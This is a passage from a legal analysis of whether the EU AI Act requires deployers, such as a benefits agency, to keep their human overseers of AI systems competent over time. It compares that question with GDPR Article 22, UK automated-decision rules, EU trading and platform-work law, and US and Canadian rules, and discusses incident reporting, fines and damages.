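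Article 26(7) gives workers and their representatives a right to be informed about the system but not to block it. It covers people who will be "subject to" the system, which may not include the caseworkers who operate it. National law often goes further. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' performance. Article 2(11) of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and encourage collective agreements that are more favourable too. A collective agreement might therefore let the agency track only team results. The agreement would not permit the agency to leave an incompetent supervisor in place, so the agency would need another way to identify who needs retraining, such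 as exercises that caseworkers mark themselves and discuss with a trainer.

Monitoring can also change what it measures. A caseworker who knows that the agency counts her overrides may reject a few correct recommendations to look diligent. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly discuss how measures against automation bias may lead supervisors to discount the AI's output too much. The resulting errors harm both the deployer and the people whose claims the caseworkers decide.

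### Can a failure of supervision be a serious incident?

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

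A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, such as serious harm to health or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition covers only harm that originates in the AI system. If a caseworker wrongly overrides a correct recommendation and a family loses its benefit, the vendor has nothing to report because the system did not malfunction.

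If the AI is wrong and the caseworker fails to notice, her failure does not break the causal link between the system and the harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis that a doctor made because an AI system misread a medical image, and treats this as indirect causation. The draft excludes harm due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", but a provider can hardly call it unexpected that people approve wrong recommendations when Article 14 requires it to plan for automation bias.

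The third row of the table is a harder case, because the AI is no worse than before and caseworkers are only catching fewer of its errors. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in the characteristics of performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the technical documentation. If the documentation states an error rate of 10 percent, a system that is wrong in 10 percent of cases has not deviated from its stated performance. But the draft also lists "misclassifications" among its examples, without further conditions, so an authority could still treat the wrong refusals as incidents.

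The refusals would also have to be serious enough to report. The draft limits reports of rights infringements to those that interfere significantly and on a large scale with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples mostly concern discrimination, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. One wrongly refused household would not qualify, but a rule that wrongly refuses everyone with a lodger might, especially if most of them belong to the same ethnic group. An ordinary miscalculation of income may breach only national benefits law, which the definition does not cover.

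Incident reporting is poorly suited to a gradual decline in supervision. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for focusing on single occurrences and simple chains of cause and effect. The paper is mainly about AI systems that interact with one another, but the same problem arises when caseworkers catch slightly fewer errors each month, because the incident did not happen on any particular day. The reporting deadline also starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident, and without monitoring nobody will notice the decline.

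Article 73 therefore does not require anyone to report a loss of supervisory competence as such, but the investigation that follows an incident report may reveal one. After reporting an incident, the vendor must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. That investigation would be incomplete without examining why caseworkers approved hundreds of wrong refusals. Under the draft, the agency must inform the vendor within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, and must make the report itself if it cannot reach the vendor.

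### What the vendor must do with its findings

The Act expressly requires the vendor to have data that lets it evaluate compliance with Section 2. Where the caseworkers' review is the main safeguard, as it is for the benefits system, the Act strongly implies a duty to include evidence of how many errors they miss. Where supervisors still do the work themselves and use the AI as a second opinion, the Act only weakly implies this duty, because Article 72(1) requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The vendor does not have to test individual caseworkers or identify those who have lost the skill.

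The vendor also has to act on what it finds. Under Article 3, post-market monitoring is meant to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. If the data show that caseworkers now catch a third of the errors instead of four fifths, the vendor can redesign the screen so that caseworkers enter their own decision first. It can also amend the instructions to require regular practice, which the agency would then have an express duty to arrange. A rule that binds only the vendor could thus lead to the duty to maintain competence that Article 26(2) does not state. However, the vendor chooses the remedy and may prefer one that does not involve the caseworkers, such as a more accurate model.

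The Commission could settle some of this in its guidance on the post-market monitoring plan, which the amended Article 72(3) requires it to adopt, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act required an implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template and a list of required elements for every plan. Because guidance does not bind vendors, a template with a heading for the supervisors' catch rate could not create a duty, but a vendor that left the heading blank would have to explain why to the authorities. If the template covers only accuracy and downtime, vendors will cite it as evidence that Article 72 requires nothing more.

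The deadline falls three months before the high-risk duties begin to apply to benefits systems. An agency that installs its system early in 2027 will have used it for more than half a year by then. If nobody recorded how many errors caseworkers caught in the first months, the vendor will have no baseline for measuring a decline.

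## What do other laws say about the competence of human reviewers?

The AI Act applies to the benefits agency's caseworkers, and data protection law already covers the decisions they sign. EU rules on share trading, safety at work and platform work also mention the skills or training of people who work with automated systems. Such a law may oblige an organisation to keep its reviewers competent whatever Article 26(2) of the AI Act means. Its wording may also strengthen or weaken the argument that Article 26(2) requires reviewers to stay competent.

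### Article 22 GDPR and the token review

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, then the advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, interpret this right as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. They give refusal of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

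The requirement that reviewers be competent comes from the authorities' interpretation of "solely" in Article 22, which does not itself mention competence. An organisation cannot avoid the prohibition by fabricating human involvement, so if an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data.

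The authorities apply this test to each decision, so it does not matter when a caseworker was appointed. Suppose the agency's twelve caseworkers handle equal numbers of claims, and two of them can no longer work out an entitlement. The guidelines would then class one in six of the agency's decisions as solely automated, even though a caseworker signed them. The agency has no duty to retrain the two caseworkers, but unless an exception applies, it breaks the prohibition each time one of them signs a decision.

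The agency could resist this in two ways. First, it could argue that "competence" here means legal power, as the equivalent word often does in French or Spanish administrative law. The guidelines would then require only that a caseworker be allowed to change the decision. That reading is weak, because "authority" already covers legal power. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the test and adds that human participation must have "a certain degree of relevance and capacity", which is closer to ability than to legal power.

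The better defence is an exception in national law. German social law, for example, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. An agency with this power does not need competent caseworkers for its routine decisions to be lawful under Article 22 of the GDPR. It still needs competent staff for the safeguards, which include a right to human intervention under recital 71, but a small team could do that work.

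A claimant also has difficulty proving that the caseworker who approved a recommendation was unable to judge it, because the agency's log does not show whether the caseworker was able to. The guidelines ask organisations to record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in their data protection impact assessment. An entry such as "a caseworker reviews every recommendation" would satisfy that request without showing whether the caseworker is competent.

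### What courts have decided about human involvement

The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) surveyed decisions by European courts and data protection authorities. It found that they had rarely enforced the earlier version of the rule and that cases began to increase after the GDPR took effect in 2018.

In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An employee who formally refuses the loan therefore does not necessarily take the case outside Article 22. In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. Both courts looked beyond the formal presence of a human, but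 neither case concerned a reviewer who had lost their competence.

These rulings do not transfer automatically to the AI Act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a human who is a necessary link in the decision, whereas oversight under the AI Act requires someone who can correct a process that would otherwise run without them. If an agency needs a caseworker's signature before it sends a letter, she is a necessary link, however routinely she signs. If a court required only that, a caseworker who had forgotten the benefit rules would satisfy Article 22 but not the AI Act, which the paper reads as requiring overseers who are genuinely prepared and able to intervene effectively.

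That difference supports the implied duty. If data protection authorities require competence at every decision under an article that never mentions it, it would be odd to require less under Article 26(2), which does mention it. The agency could reply that the GDPR already protects claimants at each decision, so Article 26(2) can safely require only a check at appointment. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about individuals, and some high-risk systems under the AI Act, such as those that manage critical infrastructure, may not make any. Once an exception applies, Article 22 also no longer requires a competent person behind each decision, only safeguards such as the right to obtain human intervention.

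The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, mainly to make the contract exception easier to use. The proposal kept "solely" as the threshold, so adopting it would leave the question of token review open.

### The UK's new rules

The UK has replaced the article. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the idea behind the token-review test into the statute, but without any mention of competence. Ministers may also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could decide that a signature is enough in a particular type of case.

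The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. Solely automated decisions with significant effects are now generally lawful if the organisation informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British agency whose caseworkers had lost their skill would owe claimants these safeguards, whereas under the old article it would have needed an exception to make these decisions. The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data. A decision on a disability benefit normally relies on health information, so the agency would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a combination of legal grounds that includes a substantial public interest.

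Under draft guidance on the new test from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, a reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks" (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). Reviewers should apply this and the other criteria to every decision about a person, and occasional spot checks are not sufficient. As under the EU guidelines, a review by someone who is no longer competent would not count.

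The ICO's list, however, concerns knowledge of the system. A caseworker who understood the software but had forgotten the benefit rules could meet the training criterion. The claimant would have to rely instead on the criterion that reviewers take the relevant data and factors into account, and argue that nobody can do this without knowing which factors the benefit rules make relevant.

The ICO's companion page, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), comes a little closer to a duty to maintain reviewers' competence. It recommends that their training cover "relevant technological developments", many of which will occur after a reviewer starts work. It also recommends that organisations analyse the outcomes of reviews, because the system may be at fault if reviewers often change its decisions. The ICO does not discuss reviewers who almost never change a decision, a result as ambiguous as a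 low override rate.

The regulator's evidence has a similar gap. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of British organisations that use AI, in which 84 percent said they check automated outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking and 2 percent reported no oversight. These figures measure how often people check, so an organisation that checks outputs would count among the 84 percent even if its staff could no longer find errors.

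The guidance is still a draft. The ICO lists the final version for winter 2026, and still called its AI and automated-decision guidance forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its 13 November report on online advertising. A statutory code of practice will follow. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, courts will have to take the code into account, but it is unlikely to take effect before 2027. A sentence in the code about keeping reviewers in practice would carry much more weight than the same sentence in guidance.

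### Traders whose skills must "remain up-to-date"

EU financial law has the clearest rule. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides details such as the timing, price and quantity of orders. Article 3 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to employ enough staff with the skills to manage these programs. Firms must specify the necessary skills, and staff must have them when recruited or acquire them later through training. Firms must also "ensure that those staff's skills remain up-to-date through continuous training" and "evaluate their skills on a regular basis".

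The article also covers the firm's risk and compliance staff, whose position resembles that of the caseworkers. They need enough skill to follow up on automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. A parallel rule for trading venues such as stock exchanges, reproduced by Better Regulation, also requires the venue to keep its staff's skills up to date and evaluate them regularly. This rule does not mention continuous training, so a venue has more choice in how it does this.

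Even these rules set no pass mark or interval for the evaluation, and they do not require anyone to trade by hand. A firm could comply with courses and an annual interview, but a firm that never checked its traders' skills after hiring them would clearly break the law.

The benefits agency can build a strong argument on this article. It can say that the EU already had a model rule on keeping up the skills of people who manage automated systems, that legislators did not copy it into the AI Act, and that a court should not add it. Lawyers call this an argument *a contrario* because it relies on the contrast between two texts.

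A claimant can answer that the Commission adopted the trading rule, as the rule's heading shows, to fill in Article 17(1) of Directive 2014/65/EU, the main EU law on investment services. That provision requires firms to have effective systems and risk controls and to test and monitor their trading systems properly, but it does not mention staff skills or continuous training. The Commission therefore treated keeping up skills as part of effective control of an automated system. The AI Act is the counterpart of the directive, so one would expect it to be equally general. Reading "effective" oversight to require supervisors who stay competent follows the same reasoning that the Commission used in 2016.

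The agency has a good reply to this as well. Legislators let the Commission write binding detail for the directive, but for Article 26 of the AI Act they only tasked it with issuing guidelines. If they were unwilling to let the Commission add a duty of regular evaluation, they are unlikely to have expected a court to add one.

The wording also differs in a way that helps the claimant. The trading article requires staff to have the skills at recruitment or after training, which leaves open what happens later, and its next sentence addresses that. Article 26(2) doesn't specify a moment, so it has less need of a second sentence.

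On balance, the comparison only slightly weakens the claim that supervisors must stay competent, but it is a stronger argument against an implied duty to evaluate them at regular intervals, because the drafters of the trading rules wrote that specific procedure into the text. A court that doubted whether Article 26(2) requires the agency to check its caseworkers at all would probably cite the trading article first.

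### Safety training under Directive 89/391/EEC

Factories are covered by a much older rule, Article 12 of Directive 89/391/EEC, the EU's general law on safety at work. It requires an employer to give each worker adequate safety and health training on recruitment, when the worker changes jobs and when the employer introduces new equipment or technology. The training must take account of new or changed risks and be "repeated periodically if necessary".

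This partly fills a gap in the AI Act. The 2026 reform left the owner of a factory with AI-controlled machines outside Article 26(2), but the owner still has an employer's duties. If an operator is responsible for stopping a robot that moves unexpectedly but has not needed to do so in three years, the employer has reason to think that repeat training is necessary. The condition "if necessary" is also useful because an employer cannot apply it without some idea of how quickly the skill fades.

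The duty covers only safety and health at work. An operator who no longer notices that the machine is producing faulty brake pads endangers motorists, but Article 12 is a poor basis for requiring her employer to retrain her to protect them. For the same reason, the duty hardly applies to the benefits agency. Its caseworkers are employees and need safety training, but a wrongful refusal of benefits harms the claimant, not the workforce. Article 12 also requires employers to train workers but does not require them to test what workers remember.

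The agency could cite the words "repeated periodically", as it cites the trading article, to show that legislators mention repetition when they want it. The comparison is less convincing here because Article 12 imposes a duty to train, which a single course would satisfy unless the law required repetition. Article 26(2) instead requires supervisors who *have* competence.

### The Platform Work Directive

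Of all these laws, the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, has the wording closest to Article 26(2) of the AI Act. It protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers, and regulates the software that assigns their jobs, rates them or closes their accounts. The directive's Article 10(2) requires platforms to provide enough staff to oversee such decisions. Those staff must have the "competence, training and authority" that their role requires, including for overriding the software. The AI Act requires supervisors to have the "necessary competence, training and authority". The EU adopted both laws in 2024.

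Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate the impact of individual decisions on workers regularly, and at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. The evaluation covers the effects of the decisions, such as unequal treatment, and does not test the people who review them. The agency could point out that the drafters set an interval for this duty but none for the competence requirement two sentences later. A claimant would answer that an evaluation is an event and so needs a date, whereas reviewers must be competent to do the job at all.

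The two-yearly evaluation may reveal lost competence anyway. If it shows that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future. Suppose the software closes accounts because of a faulty location signal that the reviewers used to spot but no longer do. The platform could repair the software. If it can't do so reliably, it must restore the reviewers' ability to spot the fault, replace the reviewers or stop using the system. The AI Act doesn't require deployers such as the benefits agency to carry out a regular evaluation that would have this effect.

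The directive also protects reviewers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. This makes it harder for a platform to remove a reviewer for overriding too often. It may also make it harder to remove one who has lost her skill, since she could claim that the platform is punishing her for her overrides. A platform that tests all its reviewers in the same way could answer that claim much more easily, so platforms have a practical reason to test reviewers even though the directive does not require it.

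Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate a courier's account. Anyone affected by an automated decision can ask a competent contact person to explain it. They can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Data protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern data protection, and fines can reach the GDPR's upper limit.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, exactly a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply to systems such as the agency's. Only four countries met the deadline, as Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026). According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), eight countries, including Germany, had not even published draft legislation by late November. A directive does not by itself impose duties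 on private companies, so a courier in Germany cannot yet rely on Article 10 against a platform. German courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Despite the delay, the first judgment on what "competence, training and authority" requires over time may well come from a courier's case. It would not formally bind a court applying Article 26(2). But the two laws use nearly identical wording and the same legislators adopted them within months of each other, so a court would need a good reason to interpret the phrase differently in the AI Act.

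### Rules in the United States and Canada

North American rules have no authority over the meaning of an EU regulation, but they show how other rule-makers have written similar duties.

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It covers "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A system like the benefits agency's would qualify if a federal agency ran it. Agencies must give operators enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks, but each agency decides what form the assessment takes. The memorandum binds agencies as an instruction from the White House, so it offers little to a claimant who wants to sue. Such instructions can also be short-lived, and this one replaced a memorandum that was barely a year old.

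California's privacy regulator took an approach closer to the European guidelines in rules that the state approved in September 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing or employment, have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a human knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Competence is again a condition of each decision, and a business whose reviewers lose it comes under the rules. The rules do not cover public agencies.

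Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019 and applies to federal departments, links training to risk. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system on one of four impact levels:

- At level I, the directive requires no training.
- At level II, staff need documentation on the system's design and functions.
- At level III, they must also complete training courses.
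- At level IV, the courses must recur, and the department must have a means of verifying that staff have completed them.

The benefits agency could use these tiers to argue that an implied duty under Article 26(2) would be disproportionate, because it would apply to every high-risk system in the EU, whereas Canada requires recurring courses only for systems with the greatest impact. That argument works against a duty to repeat courses, but few claimants would want such a duty. Canada's courses cover how the system works, and verification shows only that someone attended. A department could meet the level IV requirements with staff who had not decided a case on their own for ten years.

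### How the requirements compare

These rules tend to mention repetition when they require an activity, such as a safety course, but not when they require a competent person. The platform rules, the European and British guidance on meaningful review, and the Californian test all require competence without mentioning repetition. The same omission in Article 26(2) therefore looks ordinary, which weakens the argument that legislators rejected a lasting requirement. The trading rules are the main exception, because they require both skilled people and regular evaluation. Aviation and nuclear rules go further and set explicit measures.

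| Rule | Competence or training at the start | Upkeep | Testing of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with EU guidelines | Competent reviewer needed for a decision to escape the prohibition | Not stated, but the reviewer must be competent at each decision | None |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D, with ICO draft guidance | "Suitably trained and qualified" reviewer, in the guidance only | Not stated, but the criteria apply to each decision | None, although organisations should analyse review outcomes |
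| Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, Article 3 | Skills at recruitment or through later training | Continuous training | Regular evaluation |
| Directive 89/391/EEC, Article 12 | Safety training on recruitment and when the work changes | Periodic repetition if necessary | None |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Necessary competence, training and authority | Not stated | None, although platforms evaluate the impact of decisions at least every two years |
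| US memorandum M-25-21 | Sufficient training for operators | No fixed interval | Assessment in a form the agency chooses |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Reviewer who can interpret and use the output, if the business wants to stay outside the rules | Not stated, but the test applies to each decision | None |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Documentation from level II, courses from level III | Recurring courses at level IV | Proof of completed courses at level IV, no test of skill |

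## Would the implied duty hold up before a regulator or a court?

Whether the implied duty would hold up depends on the remedy. An authority that orders the benefits agency to check its caseworkers from now on needs only a sound reading of Article 26(2). An authority that fines the agency for not checking them last year must also show that the agency could have foreseen that reading then. A claimant who sues for damages may win without relying on the AI Act at all.

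### Three routes that share a premise

The deployer's duties, the quality management rules and post-market monitoring each support part of a duty to maintain competence. They are not three separate arguments, however, because they all assume that oversight under Article 14 works only if the supervisor can still judge the output. If a court decided that Article 14 covers only the design of the screen and its controls, the vendor would have no reason to treat fading skill as a risk or to collect data on it. The term "necessary competence" in Article 26(2) could also no longer take its meaning from the abilities listed in Article 14.

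The three routes depend on the same premise, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 percent chance that a court accepts the premise and, if it does, an independent 70 percent chance that it accepts each route. Each route then has a 49 percent chance of success. If the routes were unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 87 percent. Because all three fail if the premise fails, it is 68 percent. Success on only one route would also not give the claimant what she wants, because the routes bind different organisations. If only the monitoring argument succeeds, the vendor has to collect data, but the agency has no new duty.

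The shared premise is not especially weak, however. Data protection authorities reached much the same view of token reviews without the AI Act, and the premise does not depend on the disputed evidence about deskilling. The argument relies mainly on Article 26(2), since it alone binds an agency that buys its system. The other two routes mainly provide context, because it would be odd for the Act to require the vendor to plan for competent supervisors throughout the system's life but let the agency stop employing them.

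### What the Commission thinks of nominal reviewers

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring someone to check the output. One of the draft's examples, a tool that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit, is almost the same as the agency's system. Under the draft, that tool would be high-risk even if the case handler were an expert with full authority. This rule is broader than the paraphrase in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* by Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, which makes classification depend on whether the reviewer can in fact overturn the output.

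The draft helps the claimant somewhat, because it gives no credit for a person's mere presence. But it covers only classification. The European Commission also acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

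The draft comes closest to setting a standard of competence when it explains one exception. A system that compares completed human decisions with earlier patterns can stay outside the high-risk class if it does not replace or influence those decisions without "proper human review". The European Commission takes "proper" to mean meaningful and comprehensive, and a reviewer who has forgotten the subject cannot provide that kind of review.

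The draft also exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. If she loses the ability to do so, that reason no longer holds. But the deployer's duties do not apply to an exempt system, so a claimant could not invoke Article 26(2) against the agency using the tool.

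### Could the agency have foreseen a fine?

The wording of Article 26(2) leaves room for a lasting duty, so a court could rely on the principle of effectiveness without overriding clear text. Proportionality affects how specific the duty can be, not whether it exists. Legal certainty is a harder obstacle because people must be able to tell from the law what it requires of them, and the law does not spell out this duty.

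Legal certainty matters most where a company can be fined. Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million, or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaches of the deployer's obligations under Article 26. Its list of breaches does not include AI literacy. It also omits Article 72, so a vendor that fails to monitor faces this level of fine only because Article 17 makes monitoring part of its quality management system. Legal 500 reports that legislators added breaches of Article 25's supply chain duties to the list in July 2026.

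Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that the law define offences and penalties in advance. The Court applied a similar rule outside criminal law in *Könecke* (1984), a dispute over agricultural aid, where it held that any penalty needs a "clear and unambiguous legal basis". The European Parliament and Council accept in recital 15 of the 2026 amendments that penalties for the newly prohibited AI practices may be criminal in nature. An agency could argue that a heavy fine under Article 26 may also be criminal in nature.

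*AC-Treuhand* (2015) is the leading authority on whether an unwritten extension of a rule can support a fine. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for a cartel of chemical producers but sold no chemicals itself. The European Commission fined it €348,000, although the EU's ban on restrictive "agreements between undertakings" does not mention helpers. The Court upheld the fine, partly because excluding helpers would have undermined the effectiveness of the ban.

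AC-Treuhand objected that no court had ruled on such conduct when it was helping the cartel. The Court answered that judges may clarify a rule case by case, provided that a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. What counts as foreseeable depends on the text, the field and the people the rule addresses. Professionals must take particular care and get legal advice if necessary. The Court thus allowed an authority to punish conduct that the law covered only by interpretation, and an authority that punished the benefits agency would be doing the same.

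The comparison is imperfect because AC-Treuhand knew it was helping competitors fix a market, whereas an agency with a certificate on file for every caseworker may sincerely think it has complied. Its lawyers might also have told it that, since July 2026, AI literacy has been a duty of means and not of result, as Legal 500 puts it. That advice would not settle what Article 26(2) means, but it would make a strict reading harder to foresee.

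The law is unsettled on how much the agency's state of mind matters. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a property company's handling of tenants' data, the Court held that authorities may impose a GDPR fine only for an intentional or negligent breach, although the company need not have known that it was breaking the law. The AI Act lists intent and negligence among the factors for deciding on a fine but requires neither. If courts applied the *Deutsche Wohnen* rule here, an agency that had a sensible routine for finding problems and had seen no sign of any would not be fined, even if one caseworker had lost her skill unnoticed.

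The first fine might also be small. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000 in an earlier cartel case because its approach to consultancies was new.

### An order needs less than a fine

A corrective order tells the agency what to do in future, so the agency need not have known of the duty beforehand. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), an exporter had shipped potato starch to Switzerland and straight back to claim export subsidies. The Court held that making it repay them was not a penalty and therefore did not need a clear and unambiguous legal basis. An order to check caseworkers resembles that repayment more than a fine, because it restores the situation the law requires. The authority still needs a legal basis and must act proportionately, but a court can confirm an interpretation for the future even if it would hesitate to punish past breaches of it.

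Under Article 79, if a system presents a risk and breaches the Act's requirements or obligations, the market surveillance authority must require the "relevant operator" to correct the breach within 15 working days at most. The agency could object that its caseworkers are not part of the system, but this would probably fail because the Act counts deployers as operators and Article 79 covers breaches of obligations as well as design requirements.

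An order also removes the uncertainty that protected the agency from a fine, since the authority can punish the agency for ignoring a specific instruction. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 26 could have a similar effect. If they mention keeping supervisors competent, the agency could hardly argue afterwards that the duty was unforeseeable.

| Supposed duty of an agency whose caseworkers only approve recommendations | Would an order stand? | Would a fine for past conduct stand? |
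|---|---|---|
| Retrain or remove a caseworker it knows to be no longer competent | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Check whether caseworkers are still competent | Probably | Doubtful until guidelines or a judgment confirm the duty |
| Give every caseworker regular practice | Only if the agency has no other way to keep competent people in the role | Unlikely |
| Meet a fixed number of practice hours or hold an annual examination | Unlikely | No |

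These are forecasts. A vendor's instructions that prescribe practice or tests would improve the authority's chances in the lower rows.

### How can an authority prove that a skill has gone?

An authority can see that the agency appointed a supervisor and sent her on a course, but not whether she would notice a wrong refusal. Bauer describes Article 14 as setting a capability standard that a regulator can verify no better than a client can, and calls procedure a poor proxy for the capability. He adds that supervisors lose the capability precisely when the system is good. A system that is rarely wrong gives them little practice and produces few mistakes that would reveal the loss.

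Better logs would help with only part of this. Janssen finds that bare logs lack a record of authority and available time, which would settle whether a caseworker was free to override a recommendation. But he limits his criterion to yes-or-no findings about specific events. Competence depends on how a caseworker would do across many claims, so even a log that met his criterion could not show whether she is still competent. He also accepts that incompetent decisions may have well-structured records.

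Authorities are not well equipped to look beyond the records. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that governing AI agents effectively requires deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide. An inspector of the benefits system would also need to know benefits law.

The authority has a reason to rely on the duty to check supervisors' competence, because that duty is easier to enforce than the requirement to have competent supervisors. It is difficult to establish whether a caseworker has lost her skill, but an agency either has evidence of checks since her appointment or has none. But the duty to check requires one more step of interpretation, because the requirement to have competent supervisors is closer to the wording of Article 26(2).

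Data protection law puts more of the burden on the agency. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, while the AI Act has no such general rule for deployers. In a 2023 judgment about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court held that the agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate. If a court extended this to human review, an agency that relied on its caseworkers' review to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR would have to show that the review was real.

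### Damages before the AI Act applies

National courts can already award compensation for careless decisions. An agency that installs its system early in 2027 may not have to comply with Article 26 until August 2030, and nobody can fine it under that article before then. If a claimant loses her home because of a wrongful refusal in the meantime, she can rely on the law of negligence or, against a public body, on national rules on official liability.

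The claimant does not need an implied duty in the AI Act to show carelessness. Courts generally judge care by an objective standard, so a caseworker who has forgotten the lodger rule must still apply it as a competent one would. The caseworker's loss of skill can also be evidence that the agency was at fault, if managers put her in a role that wore that skill away and never checked the result. Once Article 26 applies, a court could treat a breach of it as further evidence of carelessness.

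A claimant can also sue a public body under EU law if it breaches an EU rule meant to confer rights on individuals, the breach is sufficiently serious, and it caused her loss. The Court held in *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996) that the clarity of the rule is one factor in deciding how serious a breach is. An implied duty to check supervisors would be unclear until a court had confirmed it, which would make it harder to show that a breach was sufficiently serious. She is likely to do better under national law at first.

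Product liability covers different losses. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly includes software. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it does not help a claimant who has only lost money through a wrongful refusal. It also does not apply to the agency, which only uses the software.

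The directive matters more where supervisors protect people from injury. Suppose a triage system wrongly rates a patient as low priority, and nurses who no longer assess patients themselves fail to notice. Courts must consider a product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. The patient could argue that a system which relies on nurses' judgement but erodes it without warning is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The vendor could not reduce her compensation by blaming the nurses, but national law might let it recover part of the cost from the hospital. The vendor and the hospital would then dispute the nurses' competence.

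The patient would have some help with proof. Bauer notes that the directive includes disclosure duties and rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation, one of which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

### Contracts that promise maintained skill

A contract can state the duty that the Act leaves unclear. Suppose the agency pays a contractor to review recommendations, and the contractor promises that its reviewers will stay able to decide claims unaided. The agency would find this as hard to verify as a regulator would. It could ask the contractor to pay a fixed sum if the reviewers miss a wrong decision and the agency can prove the failure.

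Bauer models when such a pledge is a credible sign of skill. The pledged sum must exceed the loss, because the client cannot prove every failure. If a failure would cost €100,000 and the client can prove 85 percent of failures, the pledge must be about €118,000 for the client to break even on average. The contractor must also be able to afford it, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

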